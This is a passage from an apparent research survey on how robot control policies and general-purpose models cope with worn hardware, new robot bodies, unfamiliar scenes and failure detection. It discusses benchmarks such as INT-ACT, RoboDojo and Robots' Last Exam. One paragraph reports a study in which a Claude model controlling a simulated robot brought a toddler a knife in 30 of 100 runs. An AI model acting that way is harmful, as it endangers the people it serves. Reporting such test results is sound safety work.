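The results don't quite establish this, because the 13 attributes include the camera's position, the height and tilt of the table, and the size of objects, all of which change the image. On another altered version of RoboTwin, moving the camera alone lowered π0.5's score by 33 points, so camera movement could account for much of the drop here. Repeating the test with the camera fixed would show how much of the drop could be due to mass, friction and damping.

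### Worn joints

Robots also change as they age. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, simulate four faults at the level of single joints:

- Friction can swallow small commands, because a joint at rest needs a minimum force to start moving.
- Backlash is play between gear teeth. When the motor reverses, it turns a little before the arm follows.
- Compliance means that a joint bends under load.
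- A gravity error arises when the controller holds the arm up against the wrong weight.

The RoboStress benchmark combines arm faults into seven scenarios. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of LIBERO attempts with a healthy arm, but in an average of 49.1% across the seven scenarios. Backlash that grew as the robot warmed up lowered its success rate by only about 14 percentage points, while wear in all seven joints lowered it to 29.5%.

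Further training with random noise added to the commands hardly helped. It raised π0.5's average to 51.0% but lowered π0's from 41.7% to 39.8%. Such noise resembles the jitter in *Shift & Drift*, whereas a worn joint's errors depend on the arm's pose and recent motion.

Lee and colleagues also tested two physical arms of the same type, one new and one after a year of use. π0.5 averaged 43% success on each. Its commands differed from the arm's motion by 32.9% on the new arm and 35.0% on the old one. Learning online to compensate for these errors raised the policy's success to 76% and 74%. Two arms with nearly equal results provide little evidence about ageing. The team had also fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations from each arm, so the old arm did not test it on unseen hardware.

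### The same policy on another robot

Switching to a different arm is a larger hardware change. A command such as "move the hand two centimetres forward" means the same on every arm, because each arm's controller works out its own joint angles, whereas "turn the third joint by five degrees" moves each arm differently. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) trained a policy with hand-movement commands on a physical UR3 arm and then ran it on a Flexiv arm. The success rate was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv.

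*Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026) ran π0 on a simulated KUKA arm without retraining it. π0 succeeded in 70 of 80 attempts with the wrist at full strength, and in 29 of 80 from the same starting states with the wrist at quarter strength. Most of the failures in the second test therefore came from the weak wrist rather than the new arm.

In other tests, general-purpose models fail almost completely. *SkelWAM* (2026) introduces LIBERO-Cross10, which keeps LIBERO's objects, instructions and success rules but changes the arm, gripper, mounting and cameras. According to *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), general-purpose VLAs and world-action models score close to zero on this benchmark, and the best earlier method designed for transfer averages 33.0% over five arms. On physical robots, *LAP* (2026) found that OpenVLA and the base version of π0.5 produced no meaningful motion on any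 of the new platforms.

These results conflict with *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), where OpenVLA-OFT and π0, moved to an xArm7 without retraining, still succeeded in 61.2% and 68.5% of one group of LIBERO tasks. The xArm7 is also one of the ten arms in LIBERO-Cross10, so the arm alone cannot explain the difference. The most likely cause is something else that changed along with the arm. *Cloak* (2026) argues that the main problem is visual, because the policy has never seen images of the new gripper. That would fit the UR3 experiment, which used no external camera. It would also fit the policy in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution*, which works from estimated object positions instead of images and averages 80.2% over the five arms. Swapping the arm, the gripper and the camera one at a time would settle the question and show which parts of a robot an owner can safely replace.

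### Domain randomisation and the edge of its range

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical settings for each training episode, so that the policy has to work across a whole range of them. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

where ξ is a set of physical settings, p(ξ) the distribution that the developer chose, and J the reward that the policy π earns under those settings. The method is common for legged robots, which meet changing loads and floors all the time.

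Training a robot across a range of physical conditions changes what counts as out of distribution. A robot trained with loads of up to 3 kg is still in distribution when it carries 2 kg, even if it has never carried that exact load. A test inside the range checks whether the training worked. A test at the edge shows whether the policy gets worse before the range ends, and only a test beyond the range shows how the policy performs under physical conditions not covered in training.

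Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) state their training ranges in *CARO*, so a reader can tell these cases apart. They trained four policies for a four-legged robot on flat ground, varying its body mass by −1 to +3 kg. They then tested added loads of 0, 2.8, 5.6, 8.4 and 11.2 kg on five types of terrain, with 1,024 simulated robots for each combination. The first two loads are within the training range, the second only just, and the last equals the robot's own weight. A robot succeeded if it walked 10 metres within 15 seconds without falling. The first column of percentages in the table is calculated from the published averages.

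| Policy | 0 to 5.6 kg | 8.4 kg | 11.2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 78 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| RL2AC (adds adaptive control) | 87 | 44.9 | 0.2 |
| RMA (infers conditions from recent motion) | 96 | 84.6 | 36.4 |
| CARO | 95 | 87.4 | 64.5 |

CARO gives the policy an extra input, the difference between the motor forces that a simple model of the robot predicts and those the controller commanded. It does no better than RMA with the lighter loads, and its advantage becomes large only at 11.2 kg. The plain policy handles most of the lighter cases, then fails almost completely at 8.4 kg, which a test confined to the training range would not reveal. All four policies trained with the same ranges, so the differences come from how they adapt. However, the team evaluated only one trained copy of each, and another training run might have changed the results.

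*TACT-ful* (2026) compared a new humanoid policy with a baseline on rough terrain. With 15 kg on the pelvis, the new policy succeeded in 50% of simulated attempts and the baseline in 38%. With 20 kg, which the paper describes as close to the limit of the training range, the rates were roughly 37% and 35%.

There are few physical trials of this kind. Yang and colleagues dropped their robot from a 20 cm platform three times with each of two policies. It landed safely every time with CARO and fell every time with the plain policy, but with so few drops the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.1). *RPL* (2026) tested a humanoid on a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones. The robot completed three of five runs both without a load and with a 2 kg load, too few runs to tell whether the load mattered. *SSR* (2026) reports that its humanoid withstood pushes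 while walking down stairs, and crossed perforated grids and movable pallets that were absent from training.

### The carpet

A developer can only randomise factors that someone has thought of. The website Understanding Robots retells a story from the technology chief of Fauna Robotics. The company's robot could walk on almost every surface, but it tripped on an "extremely high-friction, textured carpet". The company then bought several carpets for its office.

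The anecdote doesn't include the robot's training ranges, so two explanations are possible. The carpet's friction may have been higher than any value in training, in which case a wider range would help. Or the texture may have caught the robot's foot. The simulator would then need a new kind of floor, because a single friction number can't represent that catching, however widely the developer varies it.

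Some causes of failure lie outside the physics of walking. Understanding Robots also reports that some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of place over time. Testing the robots with different loads and floors would not have predicted this. Trials in unfamiliar places can reveal such factors, as the carpet did, but they give no estimate of how many others remain.

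### What simulated contact leaves out

Most of the numbers above come from simulators, which simplify contact. In *SIMPLE*, the physics program treats objects as rigid and approximates each shape with simpler convex pieces. This may be good enough for a mug on a shelf, but objects that change shape, such as a wet sponge or a dishcloth, need a different kind of model, with a stiffness that the tester has to measure or guess. The simulated coffee in Xu's mugs adds weight but does not collide with anything, so it cannot slosh or spill.

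Simulators can also be given settings that no real object could have. Zhang, Ye and colleagues had to narrow one range because it could put a hammer's centre of mass outside the hammer. To make their payload scenario realistic, Lee and colleagues replayed a movement on a physical arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, then adjusted the simulation until its errors resembled the real ones. The adjusted simulation matched the real arm better than random noise did, but partly because it had been adjusted to do so.

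Force sensing is even harder to test in simulation. A simulator can supply the exact force on a fingertip at every step, while a real sensor is noisy and drifts, so a policy that relies on perfect readings may look more robust in simulation than it is. Most of the manipulation policies described here have no sense of touch, which avoids this problem but leaves them without information that some tasks require. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) had simulated arms throw objects at a target, which depends on mass, balance and friction. Current VLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time. They did much better at throwing uniform objects to a fixed target when the simulator gave them the true physical properties, which a real robot would have to estimate by handling the object first.

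## Whether failures come from deciding or from acting

A robot that bumps its gripper into the side of the right mug seems to know what to do and to lack only the skill to do it. Some researchers think this holds for robots in unfamiliar conditions generally. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, conclude that a pretrained VLM gives a policy a sense of "what to do" that carries over to new situations, but that the policy has trouble carrying it out. Spelled out, the claim has four premises and a conclusion:

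1. In unfamiliar conditions, the robot usually makes the right decision.
2. It completes the task much less often than it decides correctly.
3. Physical execution causes the difference.
4. The difference is larger than in familiar conditions.
5. Therefore, unfamiliar conditions mainly harm a robot's actions and leave its decisions largely intact.

The difference in the second premise, called the planning-execution gap, is the rate at which a system decides correctly minus the rate at which it physically completes the task. If a robot chooses the right mug and the right steps in 80 of 100 attempts and puts the mug away in 30, the gap is 50 percentage points. A simulator can easily record whether the mug ends up in the cupboard, so the argument depends mostly on how the tester measures decisions.

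If robots fail mainly in acting, developers should concentrate on controllers and grippers. Otherwise, a better gripper will often not prevent the failure, because the robot will still choose the wrong object to pick up.

### How often the gripper reaches the right object

Fang and colleagues built INT-ACT, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They fine-tuned π0 on BridgeV2, a public collection of robot recordings. They tested it with objects, pairings and wordings absent from BridgeV2, and with extra objects on the table. The robot attempted each task 72 times, from 24 starting arrangements with three random seeds each.

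They recorded three things about each attempt. The robot's *intention* counts as correct if its gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. A *grasp* counts if the gripper holds that object at any moment, and *success* means the robot completed the task. The table gives the fine-tuned π0's results in percent. The last column is success divided by intention, which is roughly how often the robot finished once it had reached for the right object.

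| Condition | Intention | Grasp | Success | Success ÷ intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 | 48 |
| New object to pick up | 93.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 | 53 |
| New object to put it on | 100 | 66.1 | 24.4 | 24 |
| Both objects new | 84.7 | 56.9 | 21.5 | 25 |
| Familiar objects in a new pairing | 93.4 | 61.1 | 39.6 | 42 |
| Unusual verb | 88.9 | 63.9 | 38.5 | 43 |
| Object described by its appearance | 95.5 | 56.3 | 43.1 | 45 |
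| Instruction with a negation | 71.9 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 31 |
| Distracting objects | 82.9 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 30 |
| Object described by a common-sense clue | 89.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 | 29 |
| Common-sense clue and distracting objects | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 | 27 |
| Average | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 36 |

The gap between intention and success averages 54.1 points, which supports the first two premises. But the gap is already 51.4 points on the familiar tasks, where π0 reached for the right object almost every time yet failed about half the tasks. Most of the gap therefore exists without any distribution shift.

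π0 succeeded slightly more often when the object to pick up was new than on the familiar tasks. Fang and colleagues found that a Coke can, which does not appear in BridgeV2, was generally easier for the policies to grasp than a carrot, which appears often. Grasping success depended more on the object itself than on whether the policy had trained with it.

The last column supports the fourth premise more. Once π0 had reached for the right object, it finished 48% of the familiar tasks, but only 24% of those where it had to put the object somewhere new. Subtracting the success rate from the intention rate can hide such a change when both fall together. However, the new places included a keyboard and a wheel, and setting a carrot down on those may be harder for any robot, so the drop could come from the harder placement rather than from unfamiliarity.

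When the instruction gave a common-sense clue and the scene also contained distracting objects, the gripper never came near the right object in six out of ten attempts. One such scene had a toy bunny on the table, and the instruction asked for the rabbit's favourite vegetable. In another scene, with an orange next to a box of orange juice, all the models often moved the wrong object. These are failures of decision or perception, so better motor control would not fix them.

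In Fang and colleagues' table, π0 has correct intentions less than 80% of the time in two categories, and SpatialVLA, another VLA in the comparison, has them 17.7% of the time when both objects are new. These results contradict their statement that most VLM-based policies had correct intentions 80% to 100% of the time "across all categories".

The gap between intention and success also depends on how the policy was trained. Fang and colleagues trained a second version of π0 on BridgeV2 alone, without Physical Intelligence's own robot recordings. Its intention score was similar (89.5%), but it succeeded in 48.9% of attempts, compared with 30.4% for the first version.

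### When a change of wording spoils the grasp

Some of the comparisons in INT-ACT change only the instruction, so the object is as easy to grasp as before. In one set, the instruction describes the object by its appearance instead of naming it, for example "a purple object" for an eggplant. π0's intention rate fell only from 99.0% to 95.5%, but its grasping rate fell from 77.5% to 56.3% and its success rate from 59.8% to 43.1%.

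This result complicates the third premise. The robot moved toward the eggplant but failed to pick it up, which looks like a physical failure even though nothing physical had changed. In a VLA, a single network turns images and words into movements, so an odd phrase can make the movement less exact even when the arm goes to the right place. Similarly, replacing only the object on which the robot had to place things changed its grasping rate by up to 40% in some cases, although the object it had to pick up was the same.

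Adding a negation about an irrelevant object made the robot worse at both deciding and acting. The rate of correct intentions fell from 95.9% to 71.9%, and the success rate fell from 46.5% to 22.2%. If the robot had still completed the same share of the tasks it approached correctly, success would have fallen to about 35%. Wrong intentions therefore account for roughly half of the lost successes, and worse execution after a correct approach accounts for the rest.

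Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on paraphrased instructions. This brought its intention score with unusual verbs back to 98.6%, the same as with the ordinary wording, but its success rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. Training on paraphrases seems to have taught the policy which object to approach without making its movements equally reliable.

### What nearness leaves out

A gripper can come near an object for reasons other than a decision to grasp it. If a robot reaches past a mug to get a sponge, INT-ACT would count this as a correct intention toward the mug. The measure also ignores the rest of the plan. A robot that reaches for a full mug and then holds it upright under the tap would score the same as one that intends to empty it.

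Scoring a robot by how close it gets to the target can also underrate it. A policy that identifies the right mug but misjudges its position by several centimetres may never come close enough to get credit for identifying it.

The measure carries some information, because a gripper does not come near the right object automatically, at least in scenes that pair familiar objects in new ways. In those scenes, Octo Small, a much weaker policy than π0, came near the right object in only 9.0% of attempts. On the familiar tasks it did so in 56.6% of attempts, although it completed only 5.2% of them. But coming near the right object is a low bar for "knowing what to do", so the first column of the table probably overstates how often the policy decides correctly. A stricter measure would record which object the gripper first closes on and where the robot then tries to put it.

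### RoboDojo and GPT-6 Astra's uneven results

The most direct test of the gap between planning and execution runs a general-purpose model in a harness on the RoboDojo benchmark. The harness lets a tester replace the arm while keeping the same model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 physical tasks on three types of robot. The simulated tasks belong to five groups, which the benchmark calls dimensions:

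- Generalization (12 tasks) changes the background, lighting, clutter and target objects. Up to 25 irrelevant objects may lie on the table.
- Memory (6 tasks) requires information that is no longer visible. In one task, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot later has to pick a matching one.
- Precision requires accurate placement, such as inserting tubes into a rack.
- Long-Horizon requires many steps in a row.
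- Open tests instructions that use an open-ended vocabulary.

Along with its other training demonstrations, the benchmark provides 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place movements with random backgrounds, lights and clutter. These recordings contain none of the test tasks, but a policy that trains on them has practised with changing scenes, so the randomised scenes in the test are less unfamiliar to it.

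At its launch in July 2026, RoboDojo covered 30 learned policies. GPT-6 Astra later took first place briefly, but its results were very uneven. Understanding Robots reports that the model did well on tasks that need "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on precise manipulation. The strongest specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern, so the ranking depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contained.

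If the claim is right, one would expect this pattern from a general-purpose model. But the pattern is weak evidence, because perception is also hard in a precision task. To insert a tube, the model must work out from camera images where the hole is, and one cannot tell from a failed insertion whether the model chose the wrong point or the arm missed the right one.

### Moving objects without the arm

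The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from the company StellarEdge AI, tries to separate failures of deciding from failures of acting. It gives GPT-6 Astra an extra action that moves an object without the robot's arm. To hang a mug on a rack, for instance, the model finds the mug in the camera images and chooses a series of points for its path. The simulated mug follows this path, stops if it hits something, and settles under gravity at the end. The attempt fails if the model chose the wrong mug or put the last point beside the peg.

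StellarEdge compared this with two systems that use the arm, RoboProbe and Auriga. RoboProbe is the reference harness from Astra's original evaluation on RoboDojo. Auriga is the company's own harness and contains no task-specific code or prompts. All three used Astra on the same 210 episodes, five for each task, except that one memory episode had no counterpart in RoboProbe's results. The first three columns of percentages are success rates, and the last is calculated from them.

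| Dimension | Episodes | RoboProbe, with the arm | Auriga, with the arm | Objects moved without the arm | Share of the gap closed by Auriga |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 60 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 23% |
| Precision | 40 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 76% |
| Long-Horizon | 40 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 60% |
| Memory | 30 | 40.8 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 88% |
| Open | 40 | 30.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 100% |
| Average of the five | 210 | 22.5 | 59.2 | 76.2 | 68% |

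StellarEdge takes the rate without the arm as an estimate of how often the model's own decisions are good enough. The planning-execution gap under the reference harness is then 76.2 − 22.5 = 53.7 points. Auriga raises the success rate by 36.7 points, so the share of the gap that it closes is

$$\frac{59.2 - 22.5}{76.2 - 22.5} = \frac{36.7}{53.7} \approx 68.3\%$$

This average gives the six memory tasks the same total weight as the twelve generalization tasks. If every episode counted equally, the share would be about 63%.

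The gap between deciding and acting is clearest in the precision episodes. With the reference harness, Astra succeeded in one of 40. When the objects moved by themselves, it succeeded in 26. Astra had evidently worked out where most of the objects should go, but failed somewhere between that decision and the finished task. According to the report, the arm often missed a grasp by a few millimetres, lost the object on the way or hit the rim of a container.

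Auriga reduces such failures by showing the model the whole planned path before the arm moves and by stopping the arm if a stage ends too far from its target. With RoboProbe, the model uses the latest images to choose one movement at a time and gets information about a collision only after it has happened.

In Generalization, where the scenes vary most, the model placed 49 of the 60 sets of objects correctly when it did not need the arm. Auriga, using the arm, placed 26. That was seven more than RoboProbe, a lead that could be chance and that closed less than a quarter of the gap between RoboProbe and the model without the arm. This is the best support so far for the idea that a robot in an unfamiliar scene can decide what to do but can't carry it out.

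### What else changed along with the arm

The report's summary attributes the rise from 22.5% to 76.2% to the removal of the arm, but StellarEdge also changed the tools and the reasoning effort. The condition without the arm used Auriga's measuring tools and high reasoning effort, while RoboProbe used its own, simpler tools and medium effort. Arranging the results by harness shows which comparison is missing.

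| | With the arm | Without the arm |
|---|---|---|
| RoboProbe, medium effort | 22.5% | no result |
| Auriga, high effort | 59.2% | 76.2% |

The second row is the only comparison in which the arm changes while the harness and effort stay the same. The difference is 17 points, less than a third of the 53.7 points that the report calls the planning-execution gap. The other 36.7 points of the gap closed with the arm still attached. That improvement may come from better control of the arm, but it could also come from longer reasoning or more accurate measurements, which both improve decisions.

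Auriga's development history suggests that information matters a good deal. StellarEdge recorded the RoboDojo score, which is out of 100 and includes partial credit, for 13 versions of the harness. The largest single rise, from 30.0 to 45.5, came with a version that reorganised the harness and gave the model the exact text of the task specification. Having that text would not correct an arm that misses by a few millimetres. Part of the rise may be due to a change of episodes, since the company tested the first version on a set of 50 episodes and was using all 42 tasks by the time of this version. The score rose to 64.0 over the later versions. About half of this further gain came with versions that mainly added measurement, image zoom or depth estimates, and the rest with versions that mainly added checks and control of the movement.

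Removing the arm also removes problems that are not errors of execution. An arm has a limited reach, its elbow can hit the clutter, and it blocks the camera's view. With up to 25 extra objects on the table, there may be no clear path for the arm to the target, even if a mug could easily float out. This could explain why the gap in Generalization is so large. Planning how to fetch a mug from behind a row of glasses includes choosing the grasp, the approach and the hand. The model makes none of these choices when the arm is removed, so the 76.2% measures whether it can work out where things should go, but not whether it can work out how to get them there.

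The same action returns the object's final position, which reliably indicates whether a step worked. With an arm, the model has to infer this from measurements and images. A further run without that message would show how much of the 17 points it explains.

StellarEdge also tested its own product. It measured the harness on all 42 tasks during development and used recurring failures to decide which tools to add, so the tasks influenced the design even though the harness contains no instructions for any individual task. The company also ran the finished version in the kitchen simulator RoboCasa365, which provides some evidence against overfitting. In that comparison, also the company's own, the harness succeeded in 73.2% of 250 episodes, compared with 59.2% for the better of two agents that used a VLA.

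Other harness results support the same conclusion. On the RoboLab-120 benchmark, *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a success rate of 83.3% with GPT-6 Astra, 26.2 points higher than another harness using the same model. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the evaluation group Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls, and in 10 of 10 with controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4 minutes.

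The model had the same call limit in both of Robocurve's conditions, so some of the five failures may have come from running out of calls rather than from poor movements. Still, both conditions used the same model and the same bottles. A score from one harness is therefore a lower limit on what a model can decide, and a large gap may close without any change to the model.

### Randomised scenes and the missing comparison

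The fourth premise requires the gap to grow in unfamiliar conditions. RoboDojo can test this because its generalization tasks come in standard and randomised scenes. Auriga succeeded in 52.3% of attempts in the standard scenes and 45.6% in the randomised ones, a loss of 6.7 percentage points, or 13% of its success rate. According to the report, learned policies lost up to 33.9%. Auriga's loss is smaller whether measured in points or as a proportion, but 33.9% is the figure for the worst-affected policy, and a typical policy will have lost less.

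These losses show that the learned policies are sensitive to the scene, as the LIBERO-Plus results also suggest. The failures could come from deciding or from acting, because a VLA faced with 25 distractors might head for the wrong object, or reach for the right one and knock over its neighbour. The same is true of Auriga's smaller loss.

Testing the premise would require running the action without the arm in both standard and randomised scenes. Suppose the success rate with the arm fell from 52% in standard scenes to 46% in randomised ones, while the rate without the arm fell from 82% to 80%. The gap between the two rates would grow from 30 to 34 points, and most of the drop with the arm would come from execution. If the rate without the arm also fell by six points, the gap would stay the same and the drop would come from perceiving or deciding.

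### Free grippers and a complete robot body

Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark that opened to the public on 28 November 2026, also tests models with and without a body. Its tasks are complete pieces of work, such as making a latte or scanning goods at a till. Each task specifies the result, and the model must work out the steps. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports the first results, for nine models on 16 workflows in eight simulated workplaces.

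In one mode, the model controls two free-floating grippers and a camera it can move anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. In the other, the model controls a simulated Astribot S1, a wheeled robot with two arms, and none of the nine models completed any workflow.

In the first mode, the grippers float freely, with no joints or base to control, but they still have to hold a cup, press down coffee powder and pour milk. The mode therefore removes less of the physical work than Auriga's action does. Sina Tech describes it as pure brain work and concludes that the models' "brains" can already do some jobs while their bodies cannot, but a model that fails in this mode may have planned badly or may have handled an object badly, for example by spilling the milk.

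The sample is also small, since each model attempted each workflow only once in each mode. For Claude Fable 5.2, five workflows changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 in McNemar's test. Zero successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 21%. Several models, including GPT-6 Astra, completed no workflow even with free grippers, so their results cannot show whether having a body lowers performance.

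The modes also differ in whether the model has a free camera. A model that can move its camera behind the coffee machine will see more than one that has to look from the robot's body, so poorer perception may explain part of the loss.

It is also unclear whether the Astribot can physically complete every workflow. The designers first tested each workflow with a reference agent that had access to the simulator's internal state, and the agent completed them all. Sina Tech does not report whether that agent used the robot's body. If it used grippers not attached to a body, some tasks may require a reach or angle that the robot can't achieve.

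The results for separate steps are more informative about decisions. The benchmark contains 80 subtasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state, such as a cup already in place under the spout. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39, but only two whole workflows. Sina Tech attributes the gap between subtask and workflow results to errors that carry over, for example when loosely pressed coffee powder spoils the next step.

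That is plausible, but a simple calculation already predicts low scores. Workflows average five subtasks. If Claude Fable 5.2 had a 57.5% chance of success at each of five independent steps, it would complete about 6% of workflows, or one in 16. It completed five in 16. Either its successes were concentrated in certain workflows, or it corrected mistakes along the way. Sina Tech reported that the model spent about five hours on each workflow and constantly checked the state of the scene, which fits the second explanation.

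To check whether the simulated contacts were realistic, the researchers also had GPT-6 Astra write control programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, tuned them in simulation, and ran the same programs on a physical two-armed robot. The programs succeeded in 85.6% of the physical attempts, and the success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This supports the realism of the simulated liquids and bags, but it does not validate the results for the Astribot, because the physical tests used a different robot.

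*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three frontier models failed every test task in its benchmark of realistic physical work, and that on easier tasks success fell as robots had more joints and other independent movements to control. But the robots did not all have the same tasks. The fixed arms had 17 and the robot with a moving base had five, so harder tasks may explain part of the drop. Laurente-Ticong reports that the models in another test crossed a simulated warehouse without trouble but placed only five dishes in a rack in 90 attempts.

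None of these comparisons separates perception from the rest. A tester could do so by giving the model the true positions of all objects while still requiring it to use the arm. If this restored the model's success, the arm would be good enough and perception would be the problem. The *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which covers 47 robots, makes a similar distinction between what an agent can do with full access to the simulator and what it can do with the robot's sensors alone.

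### Wrong decisions with a working body

In Auriga's test without the arm, about a quarter of attempts failed, including 14 of 40 precision episodes and 13 of 40 open ones. Nearly all attempts should have succeeded if the model's decisions were sound, because the arm could not cause a failure. Some objects, however, may have been blocked or rolled away after the model had placed them sensibly.

Models also made poor decisions in two tests that ruled out clumsy movement as the cause of failure. In Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues found that the best model performed far worse than human operators. In HumanCLAW, models often sat down next to the couch instead of on it.

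A model can also make good decisions about a situation described in text but bad ones when it controls a robot in that situation. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The robot carried the knife successfully, but the model hadn't understood what it was carrying or to whom. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so we can infer little from these rates about normal use.

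This matters for the first premise because researchers often show that a model "knows what to do" by asking it. Fang and colleagues did this with PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, and found that it understood many of the instructions before it was trained to control a robot. But π0 may not use that knowledge when it moves the robot.

The evidence supports the claim only for general-purpose models on tabletop tasks in simulation. These models often choose correctly which object should go where but fail to get it there, and with a poor harness this accounts for most of their failures. Even with a good harness, removing the arm from the task raised success by 17 points. The third premise is partly true for these systems, provided "execution" includes problems with reach, clutter and feedback as well as inaccurate movements.

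The claim is much weaker for VLAs. In INT-ACT, rewording a request made the grasp worse, so these policies do not divide neatly into a part that decides and a part that acts. The first premise holds for simple choices between objects but fails when a request needs common sense in a cluttered scene. The fourth premise, the only one directly about distribution shift, has hardly been tested. π0's gap was almost as large on familiar tasks as on average. To show whether an unfamiliar room widens the gap, a study would need to compare results with and without the arm in both standard and randomised scenes, and nobody has yet published one.

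## Noticing failure, recovering and asking for help

A robot that has made a mistake with the mug may still avoid breaking it if it notices the mistake in time. This involves four abilities that are easy to confuse:

- Detecting an unfamiliar input means recognising that the images, the instruction or the robot's own state are unlike the training data.
- Predicting failure means estimating during an attempt that it will fail if the robot carries on. In Endsley's terms, this is projection.
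- Recovering means correcting a mistake and then finishing the task.
- Stopping or asking means leaving the problem to a person.

Noticing failure, recovering from it and asking for help are different abilities, and a robot can have one without the others. For example, it might detect that a wet mug is slipping but have no grip that would hold it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failed attempts

Suppose the mug has a bright pattern unlike anything in the training data. Its shape and weight are ordinary, so the robot puts it away as usual. The next day, one finger closes slightly too low and the robot drops a plain white mug that it has handled many times. An alarm for unfamiliar images would have stopped the robot from putting away the patterned mug, and would not have gone off before the drop.

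Successes in unfamiliar conditions and failures in familiar ones are both common in the results of Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* They raised the camera by 10 cm partway through some simulated attempts. One policy's success rate fell from 98% to 84% at moving a can, and from 77% to 53% at assembling a frame. An alarm that went off whenever the camera moved would have interrupted the 84% of can attempts that succeeded despite the move. It would also have missed the 23% of frame attempts that failed with the camera in its usual place.

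Some detectors combine unfamiliarity with other evidence of failure. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes one that flags any deviations from the demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to discard the harmless ones. *VLA-Scope* (2026) classifies the type of distribution shift from the first image and the instruction, and combines this with features of the robot's movements to predict failure.

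Predicting a failure takes more information than recognising one. A detector can recognise from an image that a mug is lying in the sink, but to predict that the robot's next movement will knock a mug over, it also needs that movement as input. *ReAP* (2026) uses separate models for the two tasks and gives only the predictive model the actions that the policy is about to carry out.

### False alarms, misses and warning time

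Most detectors compute a failure score at every step and raise an alarm when it first reaches a threshold. Researchers test a detector on rollouts with known outcomes. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failed rollouts without one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

Warning time is how long before the failure the alarm comes, so measuring it requires deciding when each failure happened. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that it needs help. It counts a failure as caught early only if the alarm comes by then. Under looser scoring, an alarm that comes after the failure still counts as a correct detection.

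Even accurate detectors often raise alarms late. In one simulated comparison from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a detector caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. On a physical robot doing a stove task, the best detector caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. With so few attempts, its true detection rate could be from about 39% to 94%. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, but that may still have been too late to prevent the mistake.

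The best signal to monitor depends on the kind of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which has two detectors. One compares successive movement plans and raises an alarm if they become erratic. This would miss a robot that smoothly and consistently puts a mug in the wrong cupboard, so the other uses a vision-language model to check a longer stretch of video for lack of progress.

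### Choosing the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a known limit on the error rate. Suppose a robot puts the mug away successfully 19 times. The tester records the highest failure score in each attempt and sets the threshold just above the largest of these 19 numbers. The next successful attempt causes a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds the other 19. If all 20 attempts come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

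More generally, the tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sorts the highest scores from n successful attempts, and uses the k-th smallest as the limit, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

A new successful attempt then exceeds this limit with probability at most α. This holds for any distribution of the score, provided the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probability of the results.

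Xu and colleagues vary the threshold over time, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be abnormal while the arm is at rest. They compute the average score at each moment from some of the successful rollouts and use the others to set how far above that average a score may go.

The guarantee limits only false alarms. With α at 5%, a detector that produced random numbers could also satisfy it, but would catch only about one failure in twenty.

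### Why the guarantee weakens under a shift

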